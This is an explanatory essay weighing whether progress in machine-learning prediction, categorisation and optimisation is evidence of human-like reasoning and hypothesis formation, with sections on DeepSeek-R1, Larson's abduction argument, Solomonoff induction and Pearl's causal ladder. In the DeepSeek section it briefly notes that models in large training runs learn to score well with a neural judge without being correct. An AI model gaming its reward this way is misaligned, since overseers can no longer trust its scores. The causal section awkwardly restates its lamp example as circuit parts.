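# Does progress in statistical prediction, categorisation and optimisation signal progress toward human-level reasoning, creativity and hypothesis formation?

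## Prediction, categorisation and optimisation, and what they might be evidence of

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers write a procedure that extracts the rules for a task from data, instead of writing the rules themselves. Most systems now called AI are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights. Broadly, engineers train networks to predict data, to sort data into categories, or to raise a numerical score, and results on all three have improved enormously since about 2012.

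Researchers disagree about what that improvement is evidence of. Some expect that a network that does these things well enough will also reason, create and form hypotheses as well as a person, and think the newest systems already show this. Others regard those as separate abilities, and think a better predictor may be no closer to having them than a worse one. The two groups disagree both about the facts and about which facts would count as evidence, so it helps to know what the training consists of.

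### Predicting the next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where an illustrative model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

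Training requires a measure of how bad each prediction was. The usual one is the prediction loss, L = −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and about 10 bits if it was 1/1000, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. In the textbook's example, the loss would be 1.2 bits for "all" and 3.6 for "that". The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the average, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

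This stage is called pretraining, and two more normally follow. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people mark the better of two responses, and further training makes responses like the preferred one more likely.

Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model could learn some mathematics by learning to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and could learn who Virginia Woolf was from a sentence about *A Room of One's Own*. But a model could also just store the sentence about square roots. The loss on that sentence is the same either way, and much of the later argument returns to this point.

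### Sorting without labels

Unsupervised categorisation sorts data into groups that nobody has defined in advance. The simplest method, k-means clustering, places a fixed number of points among the data, assigns each item to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the points stop moving. The resulting groups may not match any category people have a word for.

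The most famous case is a network that Google publicised in June 2012. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained it on one unlabelled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It was an autoencoder, a network that learns to turn an image into an internal code and rebuild the image from that code. Its nine layers repeated a sequence of three layers three times. In the first, each filtering unit responded to a small patch of the image. In the second, pooling units combined neighbouring filters, so that a slight shift or distortion made little difference. The third evened out the contrast. Training reduced the sum of the error in the rebuilt image and a penalty for having many pooling units active at once. The network had a billion adjustable connections, when other large networks had around 10 million, and took three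 days to train on 1,000 machines.

One unit in the finished network responded strongly to cat faces, although that objective included nothing about cats. In Google's public account of the work, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that the network "had never been told what a cat was" and had discovered it by itself.

The measured effect was real but modest. On a test set of 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, answering "no cat" every time scores 64.8%. The best unit scored 74.8%, compared with 66.0% for the best unit in the same network before training and 68.5% for k-means. The word "discovered" also needs qualifying, because Le and colleagues found the unit by trying twenty cut-offs for each unit on labelled test images and reporting the best result. Training had produced a unit that separated cats from other things to a fair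 degree, but it took people with labels to find it and call it a cat detector. For human faces, the best unit scored 81.7%. This fell to 72.5% when they removed the training images in which a standard program could find a face, which shows that the sensitivity to faces came from the data.

Dean and Ng also credited unlabelled data with a 70% relative improvement on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a test. According to the paper, the previous best system was right 9.3% of the time across 22,000 categories. The new network reached 13.6% when trained on labels alone, and 15.8% when trained on unlabelled data first. Learning without labels therefore accounted for only about a third of the gain, and the rest presumably came from the size and design of the network.

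Later methods did far better. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes DINO, a way of training a network on unlabelled images. With a single final layer trained on labels, the network reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet (the usual version, with about a thousand categories). Maps of the parts of an image that the network weighted most heavily looked much like outlines of the objects, although nobody had trained it to outline objects.

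### Raising a score

Optimisation can search among candidates without changing the system. It generates many candidates, scores them, keeps the best, varies those, and repeats. It can also change the system, as reinforcement learning does, by making behaviour that scored well more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the second approach in unusual detail. The company started with a pretrained language model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An automatic checker rewarded correct answers, either by comparing the final number with the known one or by running the program on test cases. Answers that kept to a set format received a second reward of equal weight. The training program then scored each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For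 example, ignoring the format reward, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right answers and lowers that of the text in the wrong ones.

The procedure rewarded only correct results and the set format, not good reasoning as such. Over the run, the model, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its answers grew longer and began to include passages that rechecked earlier steps or tried another route. DeepSeek's researchers interpret this as reasoning that emerged from the right incentives. They may be right, though the pretraining text presumably included many examples of people checking their work. Reinforcement learning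 of this kind also has to start from something that pretraining has made at least occasionally possible, because if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, which does not move the model towards a right answer.

The results of optimisation also depend on how answers are checked. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because in large training runs models tend to find answers that score well with such a judge without being correct.

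### The sceptical thesis

In 2012 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote in the *New Yorker* that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He argued that such networks had no way to represent causal relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and would probably struggle to acquire abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". He added that they had no obvious way to make logical inferences and were a long way from using general knowledge about what objects are and what they are for.

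Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, reviewed that list five years on and judged many of the concerns still valid. He attributed them to the difficulty of generalising beyond the training examples, which he illustrated with his own experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary digits, using only even numbers. They copied the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on every odd number, returning 14 when given 15, for example. The last digit had always been 0 in training, so the networks continued to output 0. A person who understood that the task was to copy the input would have copied odd numbers correctly. Marcus thought the cat detector and similar systems were useful but not an advance towards open-ended inference, and he recommended joining networks to systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In Nautilus he later called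 deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems", including recognising syllables and objects.

The computer scientist Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, put the thesis in terms of the difference between fitting functions and building models. A function turns inputs into outputs, and training a network fits one to data much as a student fits a curve to laboratory measurements. A model represents the things in a situation and how they affect one another, and a system reasons with it to get answers. For example, a curve fitted to years of tide records from a harbour will predict next week's high water very well. A model of the Moon, the Sun and the shape of the bay will do that too, and can also be used to work out what would happen if somebody dammed the bay.

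Darwiche argued that the success of deep learning mostly revealed something about the tasks. Recognising objects and transcribing speech needed only functions simple enough to fit with the data and computers available. He said standards had also fallen, since early researchers judged a translation system by how far it fell short of 100%, whereas someone reading a foreign web page is glad of anything above 0%. He added that the tasks barely matched what many animals can do. Eagles see better than any machine and cats navigate better than self-driving cars, yet no one credits them with human intelligence. One objection was that no animal plays Go, the board game at which the program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo was not a single fitted function, because it combined neural networks with search and other decades-old techniques.

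Neither man claimed that fitting functions to data could never be enough. Marcus allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, and Darwiche granted that every behaviour, intelligent or not, is some function from inputs to outputs. They doubted whether a function of manageable size, fitted to a manageable amount of data, would be enough. That doubt is empirical, and it is less clear-cut for a language model than for a tide curve, because a large enough fitted function could contain something that works as a model, if computing with one happens to be an efficient way to lower the loss.

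### The abilities in dispute

"Reasoning" covers several kinds of inference. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. If every train from platform 4 stops at Leeds and this train leaves from platform 4, then it stops at Leeds. Induction generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone concludes that the 8.05 will be late next Monday because it has been late on thirty Mondays running. Abduction, named by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, proposes a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, such as a strike to explain why the platform is deserted at rush hour. Creativity is the production of ideas or things that are both new and valuable. The philosopher Margaret Boden divided it into combining familiar ideas, exploring an established style and changing the rules of that style.

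Next-word prediction looks like induction. Sceptics and optimists disagree most about abduction, because the hypothesis (the strike) need not appear in the observations.

People who argue about whether machines have these abilities are often asking different questions, which can have different answers. One person may be asking whether the systems now perform at human level, another whether they work the way people do, and a third whether gains on one kind of task predict gains on another.

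DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system that matched or beat people at many Atari video games, and a widely shared video credited it with realising that the best way to win *Breakout* is to tunnel through the wall of bricks. Marcus cites researchers at the company Vicarious, who found that a more efficient successor to DeepMind's system failed when they moved the player's paddle to a slightly different height. The human-level scores did not come from a human understanding of walls and paddles.

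Strong performance at prediction also need not transfer to other tasks. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of ordinary web text. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, then a leading model, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million weights, tiny even for 2022, beat every participant, and the seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than average. Part of the gap reflects the unfamiliar units into which models split text, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Still, the small model could not do school mathematics or sustain a coherent argument, so superhuman prediction is not enough for human-level reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may owe their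 lead partly to broader general knowledge, and that they could predict better than people and still plan badly.

This is evidence against simply inferring better reasoning from better prediction. It does not settle whether reasoning improves as the loss falls much further, as optimists believe. R1-Zero complicates both positions, because training on problems with checkable answers raised its contest mathematics score above the average human entrant's, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it remained limited at writing and open-ended questions.

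### When an observation is a signal

An observation is a signal of a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the signal. A reader can update their confidence in the hypothesis by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

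Someone who is 20% confident that training of this kind leads to human-level reasoning puts the odds at 1 to 4. A result that is 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A result that is 10 times as likely raises them to 10 to 4, or 71%. The update depends on this ratio, not on how impressive the result looks. Better image recognition is therefore weak evidence, however large the improvement, because Marcus and Darwiche expected fitted functions to be good at perception, as did their opponents.

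Stronger signals have to come from places where the two sides expected different things. Marcus supplied some. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Language models now answer that sort of question easily, which was much less probable on his account than on the optimists'. (His own examples are poor tests by now, since the article is on the web and very likely in the training data. New ones of the same type are better.)

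Failures count by the same rule. If a system has a 90% chance of passing a test when the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance when it is false, a pass is the 1.5-to-1 evidence above and raises the hypothesis's probability from 20% to 27%. A fail is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false, so it lowers the probability from 20% to 6%. Anyone who raises their confidence after a pass must also lower it after a fail, in this case by more.

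Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent, both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 58, enough to raise a probability of 20% to 94%. If all ten reflect one underlying fact, such as test questions that resemble the training data, they count as a single result with a ratio of 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27%.

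## The argument that learning from data cannot produce explanations

Some sceptics set this kind of evidence aside altogether because they think learning from data is the wrong sort of process for producing explanations. On their view, a better predictor is equally likely whether or not such training leads to human-level reasoning, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such results together would not favour either conclusion. The argument is philosophical, and its first half is nearly three centuries old.

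### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked, in books of 1739 and 1748, what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of bread, which has nourished people so far. This seems to justify expecting the next piece of similar-looking bread to do the same, but the inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot prove that assumption, because a world in which bread stops being nourishing involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction* explains that it would be circular to argue that nature will stay uniform because it always has been.

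In an example from Bertrand Russell, retold by Tech Monitor, a turkey is fed at nine every morning, concludes that it always will be, and has its throat cut on Christmas Eve. Marcus's networks, trained only on even numbers, made the same mistake. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) argues that every trained model can make it, because training works only if the training data resemble the data that come later.

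Hume's problem applies to people too, since they also expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. The problem alone therefore doesn't distinguish people from machines. The sceptic also has to show that people have some other way of arriving at beliefs.

### Peirce's third kind of inference

Peirce thought that abduction was such a way, and gave it a schema:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
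2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is some reason to suspect A.

In the railway example, C is the deserted platform and A is the strike. The conclusion is only a suspicion, but Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In his account, we then use deduction to work out what else the idea implies and induction to test it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes a flaw that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt found in this schema in 1958. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line, so whoever uses the schema must already have done the creative part, which is thinking of the strike.

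Abduction can mean generating a hypothesis or selecting the best of several existing ones. Peirce used the word for both at different times. Later philosophers mostly wrote about selection, which they called "inference to the best explanation". *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, found that AI researchers have inherited the confusion. Some test whether a model can pick the better of two explanations and others test whether it can write one from scratch, but both groups say they are testing abduction.

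Frankfurt doubted that the schema was much use for selecting hypotheses either. Infinitely many hypotheses would account for an empty platform (a bomb scare, a film crew, a forgotten public holiday), and all of them fit the schema. Even if only a few would be satisfactory explanations, selecting them depends mostly on judging what is satisfactory, and the schema doesn't help with that.

### Larson's argument

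Erik Larson, a computer scientist who has worked on language processing since 2000, made abduction the centre of his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence needs abduction.
2. Abduction does not reduce to deduction, to induction, or to any combination of them.
3. Machine learning is induction.
4. So progress in machine learning is not progress towards general intelligence.

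Larson supports the first premise partly by appealing to everyday common sense. The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021) gives the example of somebody who steps outside, sees a wet road, and thinks of rain. But the sun is out and the pavement is dry. Then they notice a road-washing tanker parked down the street, which explains the wet road. Larson thinks people constantly choose a few plausible guesses out of "effectively infinite possibilities" in this way, and that they could not follow a conversation otherwise.

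He also has grander examples, which The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* recounts. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre when the established model had plenty of data behind it and his own had little. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the detective Dupin works out from a razor, some hair and a strange voice that the killer was an orangutan. (Dupin is not much of a witness. Poe made up the clues and the orangutan together, so nobody had to infer one from the other.)

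Larson told the site TechTalks that the three types of inference are "formally distinct", so that two of them "can't be combined to get a third". He thinks this rules out both neural networks alone and hybrids of networks and hand-written rules. He said that in machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", whereas people routinely draw conclusions that are not in any data they have seen. He calls it a scientific unknown whether machines could ever do this, and says the field first needs a theory of abduction, which nobody has.

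### Conjecture and criticism

Karl Popper drew a more radical conclusion from Hume. He argued in *The Problem of Induction* that the principle needed to justify inductive inferences cannot be a truth of logic, and he thought science could do without it. On his account, people guess theories and then try to refute them, rather than deriving them from observations.

The physicist David Deutsch applied this to AI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. Deutsch is certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thinks the field is taking the wrong approach. He wrote that building a machine that turns "experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas" is like treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. According to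 Siskin's summary in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch said in a later talk that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

Deutsch thinks the missing ability is creating explanations, and his criterion for a good explanation is that it is hard to vary. Habaraduwa repeats Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that the seasons come from a marriage contract between Hades and the daughter of the goddess Demeter. The myth would explain winter equally well with another goddess or another contract. Changing a part of a precise theory breaks it, which is why such a theory also applies far beyond the observations that prompted it. For example, astronomers can estimate when the Sun will die, though nobody has seen that happen.

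Habaraduwa uses the asteroid Ceres to contrast explanation with curve-fitting. Astronomers lost Ceres in the Sun's glare in 1801 after 22 observations, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by adjusting six numbers until an orbit fitted the observations. Habaraduwa counts this as prediction without explanation, but the form of the equation came from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and given that form, 22 observations were enough. Prediction and explanation therefore worked together, and it remains in dispute whether fitting could ever have produced Kepler's laws.

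Larson's and Popper's arguments are incompatible, though they are often cited on the same side. Larson says machine learning is stuck because it is induction, while Popper held that nothing has ever learned anything by induction. If Popper was right, a network that has learned something must have done so in some other way, so induction cannot be what limits it.

### Language as a test case

Larson concluded from his first premise that abduction is irreplaceable in "open-ended scenarios requiring knowledge about the world like language understanding", and that attempts to get by with the other two types of inference are "always doomed to fail". This was a risky prediction in 2021, and he deserves credit for making one that can be tested.

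Language models, which learn from data by the methods Larson had in mind, now follow stories, resolve ambiguities and hold conversations on almost any subject. If they really understand language, his argument fails, because either language does not need abduction, which undermines his main reason for thinking that general intelligence does, or training on data can produce whatever language needs.

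*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model has a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". The model draws each word from learned probabilities, and the result looks like abduction because the people who wrote the training text were doing abduction. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user asks a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says that the battery is most likely "based on the user's description", although the user gave no description. The phrase is there because people who diagnose cars tend to finish that way.

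That is a fair explanation of the car answer, since the web has many pages about flat batteries, but it is less convincing as a general account. Floridi and colleagues grant that models often choose explanations about as well as people do, and suggest that a model which beats people at a task may have seen many examples or learned a template. They expect it to fail when the problem has a twist that the training examples lacked. Experimenters can test this prediction. But if defenders of the account attribute every success on an unfamiliar problem to a template after the fact, it no longer predicts anything.

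They also describe a language model as sampling from what was plausible beforehand, with no step that weighs hypotheses against evidence. 

That description omits that the probabilities depend on everything already in the text. Suppose a case report lists a patient's symptoms and then the laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. To keep its loss low when predicting the diagnosis, a model has to give each disease about the same probability as its frequency among patients with those symptoms. This amounts to weighing hypotheses against evidence, although the result can be no better than the reports the model learned from.

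### Selection as probability

The same idea puts pressure on Larson's second premise, that abduction does not reduce to anything else. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for selection: multiply how probable each hypothesis was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence, and compare the products. Take the wet road beside a dry pavement, with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Share of total |
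|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 4% |
| Tanker | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 93% |
| Burst pipe | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 4% |

Rain starts out twenty times as probable as the tanker and ends up far less probable. Multiplication alone produces this reversal, without any special faculty. Some philosophers think inference to the best explanation is an informal version of this calculation. Others, notably Igor Douven, think good explanations should get more probability than Bayes' theorem gives them. The disagreement hardly matters to Larson's argument, since a program can add the extra probability as easily as it can multiply.

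Larson's answer is that Bayesian networks, which do such sums for many linked causes, are "abduction in name only". He has a point about generation, because somebody had to put the tanker on the list. One contributor to the forum thread *Does Abductive Reasoning really exist?* maintains that only deduction and Bayesian reasoning exist and that abduction belongs with the theory of humours. That goes too far, because the theorem ranks hypotheses and does not supply them. (Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor gets round this by treating every possible program as a hypothesis, but no computer can run it in full.)

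### Generation without a rule

So the second premise is plausible only for generation, and even there it may not help Larson. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan, in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000), argued that selection reduces to familiar kinds of reasoning and that generation is not inference. If having an idea is not an inference, the logical differences between types of inference do not limit what can have ideas.

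The step from "formally distinct" to "can't be combined" would also rule out induction by computers. A computer's processor does only arithmetic and logic, which are deductive, so a computer can do induction only if deductive steps can add up to another type of inference. Yet Larson says that machine learning does induction all the time. He would presumably reply that "induction" describes what the whole program does, not what the processor does. That is reasonable, but then the whole program might do abduction as well.

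A review from the Independent Institute summarises Larson's book as claiming that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program abduction. The reviewer objects that Larson never shows that programming it is impossible, and that "Don't" would suit his subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, better than "Can't". The claim that computers don't think the way we do also needs more support. Engineers train networks when they do not know how to program something. Nobody at Google, for example, knew how to write down the rules for spotting a cat. Larson also cannot say what people do when they come up with a hypothesis. He calls it a mystery, and if it is one, nobody can know that a trained network does not do the same thing.

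### The training objective and the trained system

The remaining premise is that machine learning is induction, which seems accurate as a description of training. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, agrees that language models rely on induction, though of a kind that tracks which differences in circumstances affect the outcome. But Larson needs the premise to cover what the trained system can do, and that does not follow from how it was trained.

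In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander compares training a language model to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to decide on celibacy. Similarly, Alexander argues, training shaped the network by lowering its prediction loss, but what the network computes may be quite different from a table of which words tend to follow which. He adds that brains themselves learn largely by predicting their next sensations, though his argument does not depend on this more contentious theory.

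Deutsch's own essay supports Alexander on this point. Deutsch infers that whatever lets people create explanations must lie in the few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution produced those differences without understanding anything, so a process that has no explanations can produce something that can create them.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A doctor who records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever only has to write down what happened, but someone predicting the next line of the record has to know something about the disease. Predicting human text can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

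However, a task can reward an ability without producing it. A network may lower its loss in simpler ways, such as storing the sentence about the square root of 4, and evolution has produced a great many species but only one that does physics. These replies refute the claim that learning from data cannot lead to explanation, but they give no reason to think that it usually will.

### Trial and error by machine

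Some machine learning resembles Popper's account of discovery more than it resembles the turkey's reasoning. Deutsch quotes Popper as saying that we learn by "the method of trial and the elimination of error". R1-Zero's training worked in much that way. The model produced its own attempts, without the checker supplying a method, and training made the failures less likely. In the forum thread *Creative blocks*, a commenter on Deutsch's essay argued that creativity has to be some form of search.

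A follower of Deutsch would say that the criticism came from the engineers, since they chose the checker and the model could not question it. Scientists argue about what counts as a good test as well as about which theories have passed. This seems to be a difference between R1-Zero and a scientist, but it concerns criticism, and the original complaint was that machines could not conjecture.

Floridi and colleagues make the related objection that language models propose explanations without checking them. They say that connecting a model to other systems that do the checking "only proves the point". But people do not check hypotheses by thought alone either, and Floridi and colleagues themselves list experiments and debates among people's safeguards. A fair comparison with a chemist who can use a laboratory would therefore let the model use one too.

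### What would refute it

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that machine learning is only induction. Applied to trained systems, this means that they can rearrange the explanations in their data but cannot produce a new one. A multiple-choice test of abduction cannot refute this, because the examiner has already written the explanations to choose from. A plausible answer about a car battery cannot refute it either, because the explanation may already be in the training data.

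A model that learned from data would refute the argument by producing a correct explanation that nobody had written down. Researchers could train a model only on text from before some discovery, give it the observations that puzzled people at the time, and see whether it proposes the answer. A better test would be to ask a model to explain something that is still puzzling, then run an experiment that would come out differently if the explanation were false. In both tests, researchers would have to count the wrong explanations too, because a system that makes a million guesses will get some right by luck.

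The sceptic would also have to say beforehand what counts as new. If an idea is "in the data" whenever its ingredients are, then Copernicus's theory would not count as new, because the preface to his book names ancient writers who thought the Earth moved.

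## What mathematics proves about prediction, causes and exact reasoning

Mathematicians can prove some claims about learning from data if they define the learner, the data and what counts as success. The proofs apply only to systems that meet those definitions, and real systems usually meet them only roughly. Optimists tend to cite the theorem about ideal prediction and sceptics tend to cite the one about causes, but the assumptions of both theorems matter at least as much as their conclusions.

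### An ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new symbol, gives a probability that it will be a 1. The sequence can represent text, pictures or measurements, since computers already store them as 0s and 1s. The predictor's hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program could simulate, including random ones such as the tosses of a biased coin.

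Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. As each symbol arrives, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, as in the example of the wet road. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a very short proof that such a mixture works. The probability M(x) that it assigns to a whole sequence x is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the process that really produces the data, then

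M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x)

Taking logarithms gives a bound on prediction loss. For a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss is at most K bits more than that of a predictor that used the true process from the start.

A better-known version concerns the gap, at each step, between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability. Square the gap, add up the squares over all the steps there will ever be, and take the expected value. The total is at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K. The factor ln 2 comes from converting bits to natural logarithms, and the half comes from a standard inequality between squared gaps and extra loss. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has ln 2 without the half, because it adds up the errors on both possible symbols.)

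For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, the squared gaps add up to about 347. Because this total is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero as the predictions continue forever. If the process involves no chance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the number of wrong guesses to about 1.4 times the program's length, or at most about 1,400 in this case. The program's length depends on the programming language, but only by a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

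This is the best theoretical support for the idea that prediction is enough. If a short program can express a law of nature, the predictor will eventually predict as well as someone who knows the law, even though it started with only a preference for short programs.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extends the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses the same kind of mixture to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each possible course of action, then takes the course with the highest expected reward. Hutter argues that logic and deduction don't need to be built in, because an agent that needs them to earn reward will come to behave as if it had them. A scaled-down version learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple kind of poker without being given the rules, but this is still far from general intelligence.

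The guarantee assumes that some program can simulate the process. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who said that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Even without this assumption, the K-bit limit on extra loss holds on every sequence and against every rival program, so if the mixture fails to predict a process, all the programs fail too.

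The more serious problem is that no computer can run the mixture, and nothing that a computer can run has the same guarantee. Sterkenburg proves this with a simplified version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts, we can write a second program that runs the first at each step and outputs the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, or either symbol if they tie. A computer can produce the resulting sequence, so a universal predictor should learn it. But the first program never gives the right symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Every neural network therefore fails to learn some pattern that is only slightly more complicated than the network itself.

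Real learners have to rely on an inductive bias, a tendency to extrapolate some kinds of pattern and not others when the data allow several. Solomonoff's bias towards short programs works because the predictor considers all of them, and there are more than 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits alone. The proof doesn't imply that adjusting a network's weights will find the short program or anything like it. So the theorem establishes that prediction would be enough with unlimited computing power, which Marcus had already more or less conceded. Sterkenburg also criticises treating the universal predictor as the ideal that practical machine learning should aim at.

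### Seeing, doing and imagining

Solomonoff's guarantee also covers only a process that carries on as before, but scientists often want to know what would happen if somebody interfered with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a process onto a ladder with three rungs, which *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung is association, or what one observation implies about another. The second is intervention, or what would follow from an action. The third is the counterfactual, or what would have happened if something in the past had been different.

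Suppose a control panel has two lamps, X and Y. Each is lit half the time, and they agree 90% of the time:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 45% | 5% |
| X off | 5% | 45% |

Suppose two parts of a circuit, X and Y, can each be on or off. Y is on with probability 0.5 overall, and with probability 0.9 when X is on. A technician then forces X on. If X drives Y, Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y drives X, forcing X on doesn't affect Y, which will still be on with probability 0.5. In Pearl's notation, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 under both wirings, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

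A billion more observations of the panel would not help, because they would only make the four percentages more precise. If a hidden third circuit might affect both lamps, the range of possible answers is even wider, and the probability after forcing X on could be anything from 45% to 95%.

There is a similar gap between the second rung and the third. If half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may have had no effect on anyone. It may also have cured every treated patient who would otherwise have stayed ill, and prevented the recovery of every treated patient who would otherwise have got better. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

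Elias Bareinboim and colleagues generalised these examples in 2020 in the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every system, there is another system with the same correct answers to every first-rung question but a different answer to at least one second-rung question. The same holds between the second and third rungs. (Exceptions to "almost every" exist, but a system picked at random has probability zero of being one.) Moving up a rung therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, such as a wiring diagram for the panel.

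Xia and colleagues proved that the theorem still applies when the learner is a neural network. They also proved that suitably designed networks can represent every system of this kind exactly, with all three rungs correct. Making the network larger does not remove the obstacle, because many different settings of its weights fit the observations equally well, and nothing in the observations identifies the one that is right about interventions.

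Pearl described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. He concluded from the gap between the rungs that such systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" if they have only first-rung data and no causal model, in a passage of *The Book of Why* that Xia and colleagues quote. People who repeat the charge often leave out that condition.

### Whether text is only observation

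Language models answer many questions about interventions correctly, which the theorem would rule out if they met Pearl's condition. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) proposes that learning from text exempts them. The theorem permits causal conclusions when causal assumptions are available, and text contains many of them.

The same group developed the idea a year later in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which compares two ways of learning that altitude affects temperature. One learner has thermometer readings from many towns and mountains and must work out which variable influences the other. The second reads an encyclopaedia article that gives the answer. A language model learns in the second way, and Zečević and colleagues call it a causal parrot because they think it recites the causal claims in its training text, including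 false ones.

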